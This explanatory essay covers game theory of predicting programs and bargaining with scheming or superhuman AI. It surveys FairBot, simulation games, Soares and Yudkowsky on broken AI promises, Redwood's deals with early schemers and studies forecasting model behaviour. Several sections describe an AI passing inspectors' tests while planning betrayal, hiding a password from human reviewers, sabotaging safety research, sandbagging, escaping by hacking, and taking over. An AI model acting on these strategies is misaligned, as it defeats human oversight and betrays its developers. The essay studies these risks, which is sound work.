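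A program that cooperates exactly when its opponent does is safer than CooperateBot, because it gets 1 instead of 0 when the opponent defects. If opponents cooperate with probability v, it earns 1 + v on average. But its code is harder to check, so weak opponents may cooperate with it less often. Suppose they cooperate with CooperateBot 95% of the time and with the conditional program 60% of the time. CooperateBot then earns 1.90 on average and the conditional program earns 1.60. If they cooperated with the conditional program 92% of the time, it would earn 1.92 and be the better choice.

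The stronger program's designer may be able to get most of both advantages by adding a list of weaker programs that will cooperate in return. If the opponent's code is on the list, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it uses its full reasoning. An opponent on the list can ignore everything after the first few lines of code. LaVictoire and colleagues dislike such lists because they require designers to anticipate each other's programs. But when the weaker program is a FairBot, only the stronger program's designer has to anticipate the other's program.

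A program that cooperates because a search fails can be hard to predict, even if the program is short. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds a proof, and otherwise cooperates. To predict its cooperation, a FairBot has to prove that no such proof exists up to the limit. Whether a FairBot can do this within the same limit depends on an open problem in logic. A program with a much higher limit can prove that a weaker program's search fails, but the weaker program may be unable to do the same. A stronger program's cooperation is therefore easier to predict if it results from a successful search.

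Critch and colleagues asked when FairBot's presence would lead a whole population of programs to reward legible cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Under one assumption about the open problem, all 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, with FairBot present in every one. Under the opposite assumption, 959 did so. The simulations show an incentive to cooperate with FairBot, but all the programs had the same limit, so the results don't show how that incentive changes when some programs are weaker.

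### Paying to simulate the other player

A player can also predict a program by running it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can do this and has to pay for it. In the main example, Alice decides whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, she turns the AI down and neither side gains anything.

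Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI, Bobble, in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. Bobble still can't be expected to cooperate every time. If it did, Alice would skip the test and trust it, and Bobble would then gain by defecting. Each side therefore randomises so that the other has no reason to change its behaviour.

Let d be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice's average payoffs are

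trust blindly: 25(1 − d) − 100d

simulate first: 25(1 − d) − 7.

Alice gains the same on average from trusting blindly as from simulating when Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating. It gets $150,000 from defecting if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. At these rates, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

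| Cost of simulation | How often the AI defects | How often Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Above $20,000 | Irrelevant, since Alice walks away | Never | $0 | $0 |

A weaker simulator has to pay more for the same prediction. Up to $20,000, a higher simulation cost makes Bobble, the AI, defect more often but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. Above $20,000, cooperation collapses. Cooperation can also fail when simulation is cheaper, because there is another equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks away without simulating. With a $7,000 fee, this equilibrium requires Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time.

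Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem excludes some games with ties, and it assumes that the simulation reveals the simulated player's exact move, even if that player chooses at random.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, drop this assumption, so Alice learns only how often the AI cooperates. In their version, cooperation earns each side $20,000, while defection costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than five times in six, because her expected profit is then positive. Its owner therefore has no reason to make it cooperate much more often than that. But at that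 rate her profit wouldn't cover the simulation fee, so she doesn't simulate and walks away as before.

Alice does better if she can partially trust the AI. Suppose a more cautious arrangement earns each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and costs Alice only $25,000 if it defects. The AI must now cooperate about 88% of the time to win her full trust. At that rate, full trust is worth almost $5,900 to her on average, enough to pay for a $2,000 simulation. The owner will still sometimes submit an AI that always defects, but rarely if simulation is cheap.

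### When simulation makes things worse

Simulation can hurt the player who does it, for the same reason that foresight hurts the stronger player in the ten-dollar game. In another example from the 2023 paper, Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right:

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | Alice 0, Bob 3 | Alice 1, Bob 2 |
| Alice chooses down | Alice 2, Bob 1 | 0 each |

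If Alice can't see Bob's choice, left is better for him whatever she does, so she chooses down and gets 2. If Bob knows that she will simulate him, he can choose right. Her best response is then up, which gives her 1 and Bob 2. Simulating Bob therefore halves her payoff, even if the simulation uses no resources.

In other games, simulation hurts both players. Suppose Alice and Bob could each earn 100 from a joint business, with Bob keeping the money in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice can't predict the password, guessing is too risky and the business succeeds. If she can easily simulate Bob, she will learn the password and steal the money, so he refuses to work with her. A simulation that revealed only the probabilities of Bob's choices would not reveal a password he picked at random. The 2024 paper proves that this more limited simulation can be better for the players when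 cooperation depends on privacy.

When one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In some other games, both players do best when simulating lowers the simulator's payoff somewhat, but not so much that it isn't worth doing. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can decide for every game whether simulation will benefit both players.

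### Looking cooperative and defecting

A stronger program cannot fool a FairBot that has the program's real code and uses sound axioms, because any proof that the program will cooperate must be correct. The program may be able to fool an opponent that relies on weaker evidence.

One such opponent is CUPOD, a lenient program defined by Critch and colleagues, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent defects. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than that. A limit of a billion characters is enough to catch such a simple defector, but a stronger program could still hide its defection in code that takes longer to analyse. Despite their leniency, two copies of CUPOD with high limits defect against each other, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

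Duclaux and colleagues proved that FairBot exploits CUPOD whenever the two programs have equal limits. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, and the same swap turns every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

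A stronger program can also supply false code or change its code after the opponent has read it. Simulation also requires that the simulated program be unable to tell a simulation from the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues analyse this kind of deception in general. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that makes any chosen move, without the opponent seeing a difference. For example, a program might cooperate on every test its opponent can run and defect on anything that doesn't look like a test. In any equilibrium without randomisation, a player who can do this makes the best response to the other's move, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. The other player then does best by defecting too, so both get a payoff of 1, even if only the stronger player can deceive.

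Partial information can be enough for cooperation if it makes such substitutions detectable. Duclaux and colleagues ran their eight programs again with only a noisy signal of which opponent each one faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of only 50% could cooperate once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed a signal that identified the opponent exactly.

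## Humans deciding whether to release or bargain with a superhuman AI

People who build an AI more capable than themselves will have its code, as FairBot has its opponent's, but they may be unable to predict what the AI would do years after they release it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, argued in 2022 that theories such as FDT and UDT do not imply that such an AI would share its gains with its makers anyway. He thinks some people hope it would because they misunderstand why these theories recommend cooperating in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent takes one box only because that gets it more money. If somebody filled the boxes without regard to what it would choose, it takes both. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it normally defects.

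### Releasing an AI on a guess

Soares imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips, a standard example of a goal that places no value on people. Humans have it locked up and offer to release it if it will later leave them half the universe, but nobody can force it to keep the agreement once it is out.

The humans inspect the AI's code without fully understanding it. The AI looks to them like the kind of agent that keeps bargains, and they estimate a 50% chance that it will give them half the universe as agreed. That works out to 25% of the universe on average, which is more than they expect from the next AI somebody builds, so they let it out.

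The humans would, by the same reasoning, release any AI that looked the same to them, including one that meant to keep everything. The AI's later choice therefore has no influence on whether it gets out, and breaking the promise gets it twice as many paperclips. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no reason to keep its promise to people who decide in this way, so they should have judged its chance of doing so to be far below 50%.

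Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their scenario, a laboratory is negotiating with an AI that it could still shut down. A reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both the AI and humanity, so both sides badly want a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the AI might be able to bind itself, but the humans can't tell whether the commitment will hold or whether the mature AI will look back and decide that it was foolish.

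Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. That chance depends on the buyer, because a dealer who sees that a customer can't judge cars will bring out the broken ones, but may still deal honestly with a mechanic. They expect a superintelligence to behave like this dealer. Two superintelligences could make a deal by reading each other's code, as two FairBots do, or by jointly building a third AI that both trust.

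An AI might also keep its word because it valued doing so, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely. They argue that human honour is a shortcut that evolved in creatures who dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours, and that training an AI would probably produce something else. Even among people, honour often fails once one side becomes much stronger. European colonists broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist, much as a player might defect in the last round of a repeated game.

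This forecast about training is less certain than the argument about guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in the supplement that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals. They expect this to break down as an AI becomes superintelligent, and point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. If they are wrong, and some AIs continue to value their promises for their own sake, those AIs will keep their deals whether or not anyone could have caught them cheating.

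### How much the humans have to be able to tell

Soares gives no formula for how well the humans must discriminate, but the sensitivity rule can supply one. Call an AI that will honour the bargain a keeper and one that won't a traitor. Let q1 be the chance that the humans release the AI if it is a keeper, and q2 the chance that they release it if it is a traitor. A keeper retains a share s of the universe and a traitor retains all of it, so on average they get s × q1 and q2. Keeping the promise is the better procedure when

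s × q1 > q2.

The calculation assumes that the AI values every part of the universe equally, gets nothing unless the humans release it, and would never face consequences for betraying them.

If the AI is to keep half, q1 must be more than twice q2, so humans who would release a keeper 80% of the time must release a traitor less than 40% of the time. If the AI is to keep 99%, they can release a traitor up to 79.2% of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that the share humans can hope to receive is at most 1 − q2/q1.

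| Chance of releasing a keeper | Chance of releasing a traitor | Upper limit on the humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 10% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | Nothing |

Humans who can barely discriminate should therefore ask for very little, though 1% of the universe would still be an enormous amount. The last row applies to humans who rely on a guess.

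The other assumptions matter too. Suppose an AI that the humans refuse to release still expects a share b, perhaps because it might escape or because another team might let it out. The condition becomes

(s − b) × q1 > (1 − b) × q2.

With b at 0.2, an AI that would keep half needs q1 to be about 2.7 times q2 instead of twice. With b at 0.5 or more, it won't agree to keep only half. Soares thinks b would be close to 1 for a real superintelligence, because it would hack or manipulate its way out. If competition from a close rival makes a company release its AI whatever it finds, q1 and q2 are both 1.

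An AI that cares less about each additional galaxy is easier to bargain with. If half the universe is worth 90% as much to it as the whole, q1 needs to be only about 11% higher than q2.

Soares considers the objection that humans could at least get a single star system, about one part in 10^24 of the reachable universe, because inspecting an AI seems bound to make people at least that much more likely to release one that would keep its bargain. Soares answers that people probably would approve aligned AIs, whose goals suit humanity, more often than misaligned ones, but this compares different AIs. The AI's decision depends on whether these people would have acted differently if its own later choice had been different. The predictor that looked only at age failed in the same way.

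A released AI can also go through the records, or scan its releasers' brains, and establish that nobody looked at the part of its code that mattered. To be confident enough to keep the last star system, it needs about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. Soares thinks this is feasible for an AI that can devote a star's worth of resources to the question.

An AI in Soares's story acts on what it finds out after its release, like the UDT agent in Drescher's problem. Even if it fixed its policy early, it could choose to pay only those humans whose check would have exposed a traitor. Such an AI passes every check that works and pays nobody else. It does at least as well as one that always pays, so fixing the policy early doesn't help humans who can't check.

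### Looking trustworthy

An AI that would keep its promise has a reason to make itself easy for humans to understand, but an AI has a stronger reason to seem trustworthy while planning to cheat. If humans release anything that looks like a promise-keeper 80% of the time, a keeper that retains half the universe gets 40% of it on average, while an AI that imitates a keeper perfectly and then takes everything gets 80%. The imitator can also make any argument that a keeper could make in its own favour.

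The AI could give the humans tools for reading its mind, but they would have to check the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that isn't yet very intelligent may be mistaken about what it will do once it matures, while a very intelligent one can probably fool its inspectors.

Soares argues that an AI could deceive humans without ruining its reputation with more capable partners, such as alien superintelligences. In his example, the AI hides a password in a part of its mind that humans don't understand. It cooperates with anyone who can read its code well enough to find that the password is "potato", and betrays everyone else. The humans recognise most of its reasoning as cooperative and let it out. An alien superintelligence later finds the password and gets its cooperation.

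Hiding a password makes the AI's code more complicated, so the AI might lose partners who could have understood the simpler version. Soares doesn't know whether this loss outweighs the benefit of hiding it. But the AI gains half a universe by cheating its makers, so honesty would be the better choice only if all its other partners together offered more than that.

### Would a reliable check make the bargain unnecessary?

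Even if humans could tell an AI that would keep its promise from one that would break it, they would also have to know what the AI was promising. The AI might attach the phrase "half the universe for human flourishing" to a concept that produces vaguely human-shaped piles of paperclips. The humans would need to find the right concept in its mind and confirm that the promise bound the whole mind, with no hidden part that could overwrite it later. Soares argues that anyone who could do all this could build an aligned AI and would have no need to bargain.

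One might reply that checking is usually easier than building. Soares's answer is to make the untrusted AI do the building. The humans keep it suspended unless it writes the code for a second AI that they can see would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want on reflection, so they don't have to rely on a promise about the distant future. If it refuses, they store it and try another.

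This is a problem for anyone who expects to check everything a superintelligence will ever do, but less of a problem for more modest bargains. For example, people might be able to confirm that an AI told the truth about code it sabotaged last month, even if they couldn't judge a plan for the universe.

### Bargaining with an AI that is too weak to take over

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is about modest bargains of this kind. A schemer is an AI that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Redwood calls a schemer early if it has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

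An early schemer has poor alternatives to a deal. It can't expect to win a fight with humanity, and more capable models will soon replace it. One of these may take over, but it will probably have different goals from the early schemer's. The early schemer could try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even though they could work openly. It could also help the later AI and hope for a reward. Stastny and colleagues compare this, with some hesitation, to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful.

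An invented example shows how much both sides might gain. Suppose that without a deal, humans have a 70% chance of controlling the future, a later AI has 29.5% and the early schemer has 0.5%. With the schemer's help, the humans' chance rises to 80% and the later AI's falls to 20%. If the humans promise the schemer 2% of whatever they end up controlling in return, the schemer expects 1.6% of the future instead of 0.5%, and the humans expect 78.4% instead of 70%.

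In return for payment, the scheming AI might demonstrate that it is misaligned, report security holes, or stop sabotaging safety research. The developers would give the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and the AI could spend it on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept the deal.

A deal with an early schemer is very different from releasing a superintelligence because the schemer works before it is paid. The humans still hold the money when they assess its work, whereas a released superintelligence already has everything it wants and the humans depend on its promise. The deal is also compatible with most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about promises. They deny that a weak AI can bind the superintelligence it may become, but an early schemer only has to promise how it will behave while it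 is weak.

### Checking now and checking later

Some things an AI could offer in a bargain are easy to check. If it says it has hidden a flaw in a program, engineers can look for it. If it says it has pretended to be bad at a task, it can show this by doing the task well. Alignment research is harder to assess, and people may not learn for years whether the AI held back its best ideas. A promise not to attempt a takeover is even harder to verify, because good behaviour today is consistent with waiting for a better opportunity.

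Stastny and colleagues propose postponing the difficult judgements. Developers would keep records of what the AI did, and people would examine them once they had AIs they could trust and much better methods for reading a model's internal workings. Suppose the payment for honesty is worth four times what the AI could gain by cheating. The AI then does better by being honest if the later judges are more than 25 percentage points more likely to pay an honest AI than one that cheated. Today's humans might not be able to tell the two apart that reliably, but they would be leaving the decision to a much stronger predictor.

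Postponing payment fails if the AI strongly prefers to be paid now. It also fails if cheating might lead to a takeover, since the judges would then never examine the records. The deal does give the AI a reason to prevent a takeover, because it is paid only if humans remain in control.

A 2026 taxonomy sorts the barriers to such deals into three groups: too little to gain from trading, the AI's distrust of humans, and the humans' distrust of the AI. These combine roughly by multiplication, so a generous offer can make up for some distrust, but not for one side's certainty that the other won't honour the deal.

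Bargaining could gain little if capabilities jump quickly, because a model might be safely under control one month and too powerful to buy off the next. A company or research group can also offer money but cannot promise a share of the far future on behalf of everyone else. The AI may also be too inconsistent to bargain with, since a model runs as many separate copies and one copy's agreement may not affect what the others do.

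A subtler weakness of delayed judgement is that an AI good at AI research, and so worth paying, will also know a lot about which kinds of cheating people can detect. It may therefore behave well only on work it expects someone to examine.

Paying for evidence that an AI has schemed can encourage it to scheme. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model might then scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. The offer would be safer if it covered only what the AI did before it could have known about the payment.

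These difficulties all favour small deals that both sides can complete quickly. Such deals would mostly give humans evidence that an AI is misaligned. Humans would gain much less than half the universe, but the evidence might persuade a company not to deploy the next model.

### Testing the AI in a simulation

A more speculative proposal is for later, more powerful people to test how an AI behaves after a takeover. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi supposes that humanity builds an aligned superintelligence in some worlds and fails in others. In the successful worlds, people simulate many civilisations on the verge of building advanced AI, realistically enough that a young AI can't tell the simulations from reality.

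When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch whether it leaves humans alive and free on Earth, and whether it alters its own code so that it will never harm them, before it becomes intelligent enough to find out where it is. If it does both, they give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise they stop it, and it gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world has to consider that it may be in such a test. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one if it isn't, so sparing Earth pays when

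10p > 1 − p,

or when p is above 1/11, about 9%. Even a CDT agent would accept this reasoning, for the same reason that it might take one box if it could be Newcomb's predictor's simulation of itself.

The humans can't read the AI's code, so the scheme relies on simulators who observe its behaviour directly and are no longer weaker predictors than the AI. Soares rejected simpler versions of the idea in 2022, arguing that humans today can't build a convincing simulation and can't offer an AI more than they are asking it to give up. Matolcsi avoids both objections by relying on a civilisation that already controls much of the universe, and by asking the AI for one planet instead of half of everything.

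One weakness is that the AI might lose much more than a planet by sparing Earth, because using Earth as a factory might let it start colonising space sooner. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. That is far more than ten planets, though a civilisation with a comparable share of the universe could raise its offer. An AI in a hurry to seize power might also kill billions of people, even if it meant to spare the survivors.

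In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Bushnaq objected that a misaligned AI that wins could run simulations of its own, so that young AIs would expect to get away with ignoring the offer. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally would not offer more.

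Soares replied that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the outside world. He thought the scheme works only to the extent that surviving civilisations give up resources on behalf of those that fail, and there may be too few survivors. If failure has deep causes, almost every world that resembles ours will fail. Survivors separated from us by 75 lucky coin tosses couldn't get us a single star, even if they traded everything they had. Matolcsi thought success was much more likely than that, and said that the people who give up resources need not come from a world that split from ours recently.

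While the two were negotiating a bet, Soares conceded part of the argument. He agreed that a misaligned AI should be willing to accept the trade if the simulations are convincing enough, at least when it cannot predict from its own values that the offer is meant for other kinds of AI. The AI must still believe that somebody would give it what the trade promises.

### Can the AI trust the humans?

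Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that once he and his friends were safe, ten planets might seem too much to give up for people in other worlds. Wei Dai answered that Matolcsi had no way to commit himself, because his future self could ignore the vow, just as an adult can ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it covered only one part in a hundred million of the fortune. Buck Shlegeris advised him to commit only to thinking carefully about the plan later. An AI that relies on humanity's promises therefore has much the same problem as humans who rely on a young AI's promises.

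An early schemer has further reasons to doubt its developers' offers. They control what it sees and remembers, and they often test models in invented situations. The AI has no legal standing to enforce a contract. Admitting that it is misaligned gives its developers a reason to retrain it or shut it down before it receives anything in return. The AI is often the weaker predictor in these negotiations, because its developers can run it repeatedly and it cannot run them.

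In the example of the early schemer, the promised share was worth 1.6% of the future and the schemer's alternative was worth 0.5%. If the schemer thinks there is a 50% chance that the humans will keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.8% and it should still accept. At 25%, the offer is worth 0.4%, which is less than the alternative, so the humans would have to promise more than 2.5% of what they control instead of 2%. Stastny and colleagues note that raising the offer only helps up to a point, because an implausibly generous promise is harder to believe.

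The more fake offers developers make, the larger a genuine payment must be for an AI to have reason to accept. Suppose an AI would lose something it values at 1 by admitting misalignment, and a genuine payment for admitting it is worth 4 to the AI. It should accept if more than a quarter of the offers that look like this one are genuine. If its developers make nine fake offers for every genuine one, the payment would have to be worth more than 10.

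Lukas Finnveden suggests three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Companies could refuse to deceive AIs about deals, even in experiments. They could choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. They could also promise to compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if somebody had deceived it. That promise would give an AI a reason to accept an offer that might be fake, as long as it trusted the promise.

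Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated staff could use the honesty tags, and the company would log each use and publish quarterly reports. It would save the weights of every model it deployed so that it could compensate the model later. The draft makes exceptions for false statements in pretraining data and for some safety tests on models that have learned not to trust the tags.

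A company cannot prove to an AI that a policy of this kind is real, because the company also chooses the data from which the AI learns about the policy. But an AI may be able to judge how difficult the evidence would be to fake. A model that does advanced AI research has to know a lot about how developers plant false beliefs in models and how well this works. If faking an offer convincingly would take more resources than honouring it, the offer is probably real. An AI could also set aside the possibility that everything it believes is false, because in that case no choice would do it much good. This reasoning is only as reliable as the AI's knowledge of those methods, which developers could also try to corrupt.

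An AI needs much less trust in people if it can verify their payment at once and nobody can take it back, or if they have kept their word before. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about AIs' promises, but they think people should keep their own. They object to users who, around mid-2024, promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer without intending to pay.

Researchers have already made AIs a few real offers. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, tested whether Claude 3 Opus would object openly to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving the experimenters. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. Offering money had no more effect than offering to let Claude take its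 objection directly to Fish. The experiment adds to the record of promises people have kept to AIs, but it is weak evidence about how to bargain with a scheming AI that wants resources.

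## How well people and weaker models predict today's AI systems

Whether people can bargain with a superhuman AI depends on how much more often they would release one that keeps its promises than one that breaks them. Research on today's systems mostly measures how accurately a person, a statistical method or another model forecasts what a system will do. These results need some interpretation, because a forecaster can be accurate without being sensitive to differences between agents. For example, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right 99% of the time if 99% of agents one-box.

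### What past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an observer who has only watched an agent can conclude about its choices in a new situation. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has data on the results of each decision in that environment.

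In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients had a particular level of blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. The AI now has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at that level.

The observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment, even if A seems more likely, because the other 60% of patients never had this blood pressure in training and nobody has seen how they would respond. If A failed for all of them and B worked for all of them, A would succeed for 40% of patients overall and B for 80%. If the opposite were true, A would succeed for 100% and B for 20%. The AI's expected gain from choosing A over B could therefore lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, and beliefs at either end of this range fit everything the observer saw.

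More experience of the new condition would help. Let s be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. The observer can rule out B if

s × (a − b) > 1 − s.

With the success rates in the example, s would have to be above two-thirds.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, no record of its behaviour lets the observer rule out any decision. The observer's predictions also become less precise if the agent pursues a goal that only resembles the one in the data. For example, if the AI has its own idea of a healthy patient, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows health, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two goals are related, the limit falls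 to −1, the lowest possible value.

Releasing an AI changes its situation, because people could shut it down before and can't afterwards. If an AI that would keep its bargain and one that would break it have the same record, an observer who relies on the record will release both equally often, so the observer's sensitivity to the difference is zero. Watching for longer doesn't help unless the AI sometimes has a real chance to break a promise and get away with it.

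These are worst-case limits, though, because they cover every world model that fits the data, however far-fetched. An observer with reasonable views about which models are likely might do much better than chance. The limits also don't apply to someone who can inspect the AI's internal workings.

### No checker works for every program

A more sweeping argument is that nobody can predict an arbitrary AI even with its complete code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) base it on Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It would apply to "never produces an output that violates human values", if someone could define that property, because some programs have it and others don't. As in the earlier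 diagonal construction, a program could run any proposed checker on its own code and then misbehave if the checker approved it.

The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but a particular program may be easy to check, as Melo and colleagues point out. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed input size always finishes, so in principle a checker could try every input, but this would take far too long. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10^301 possible values. A language model running in a loop as an agent might never stop, but limiting its number of steps makes the question decidable again. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the argument and notes a similar limit. Rice's theorem concerns behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, and facts about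 a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable.

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. They also suggest a filter that replaces any output a judging program rejects. The filter needs a judge that can recognise a bad output, and people have no such judge when the output is a plan for the universe.

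The argument doesn't show that sensitivity must be low. Newcomb's problem requires only 50.05% accuracy, and undecidability doesn't rule out a predictor that is allowed to make mistakes. A predictor that must never approve a traitor can still refuse to decide in difficult cases, as FairBot does when it finds no proof. Suppose such a predictor approves 1% of trustworthy AIs and no untrustworthy ones. Under the simplest version of the release calculation, that would be enough for an AI to keep a bargain that left it any positive share, although people would turn away 99% of trustworthy AIs. Rice's theorem doesn't address whether anyone can build even this predictor for a large neural network in practice.

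### People's expectations

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extrapolate from what they have seen a language model do. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people learning whether a model had answered a question correctly and judging how it would do on others. People generalised in consistent ways that a language-processing program could learn to predict.

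The models sometimes did worse than people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People come to trust a capable model because it does well on some questions, and then they trust it on others where it is unreliable.

The models in this study are now old, and the study measured people's beliefs about the models' ability. A model's willingness to keep a promise may be harder to judge, because people can check an answer but seldom learn why a model behaved well. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people's forecasts improve as models do.

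### Models forecasting other models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a larger comparison of forecasters. The study measured 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, sycophancy and breaking an operator's policies. Six of the models were small or mid-sized. The other six were three frontier models, each counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each evaluation had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or university subject, and the evaluation measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when someone pushed back.

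A forecaster then predicted these rates. Its score was the correlation between its forecasts and the measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the forecast uses | Who makes it | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
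| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| How other models behaved | A simple average | 0.53 |

The best forecast uses no information about the model being predicted, only the average of other models' results. It works well when models resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.89 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and fails when they differ, with a correlation of −0.09 on one of the tests of agents following policies. However accurate it is, this forecast has no sensitivity to the model itself. If somebody secretly retrained the model to cheat, the forecast would stay the same. Models may well differ in whether they keep their word, so this forecast may be a poor way to predict whether a particular AI will.

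Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts are more relevant to a weaker predictor. They depend on the record of the model being forecast, so they can change when its behaviour does. Claude Sonnet 4 also used these records better than the models themselves did, although some of those models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, were newer and more capable. But the average includes small models too, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a forecaster loses as the capability gap grows. A correlation across situations also doesn't translate directly into a difference between q1 and q2. Measuring that difference would require a forecaster to distinguish between two versions of one model trained to follow different procedures.

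*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives some evidence on whether larger models are harder to forecast. It covers eleven models from two families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, none of them large by current standards. For each model, a statistical method used responses to 44 prompts to estimate the highest probability of a bad response to any prompt in a much larger set. As a simple stand-in for bad responses, the test counted those that began with a word fragment from a blocklist.

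In the Gemma 3 family, the typical forecast at the worst set size was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the one-billion-parameter model and 246 for the largest. The error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. Such errors would matter a great deal in a bargain with an AI, because it may need to break its promise only once.

### Forecasters that specialise in one model

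A forecaster can also learn from many runs of a single model. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), the forecaster reads one transcript of a model's reasoning and answer, then estimates how likely the model is to give that answer again or which parts of the prompt caused it. The training data come from rerunning the model and altering its prompts, so no human has to label anything. Once trained, the forecaster can make a prediction without running the model again.

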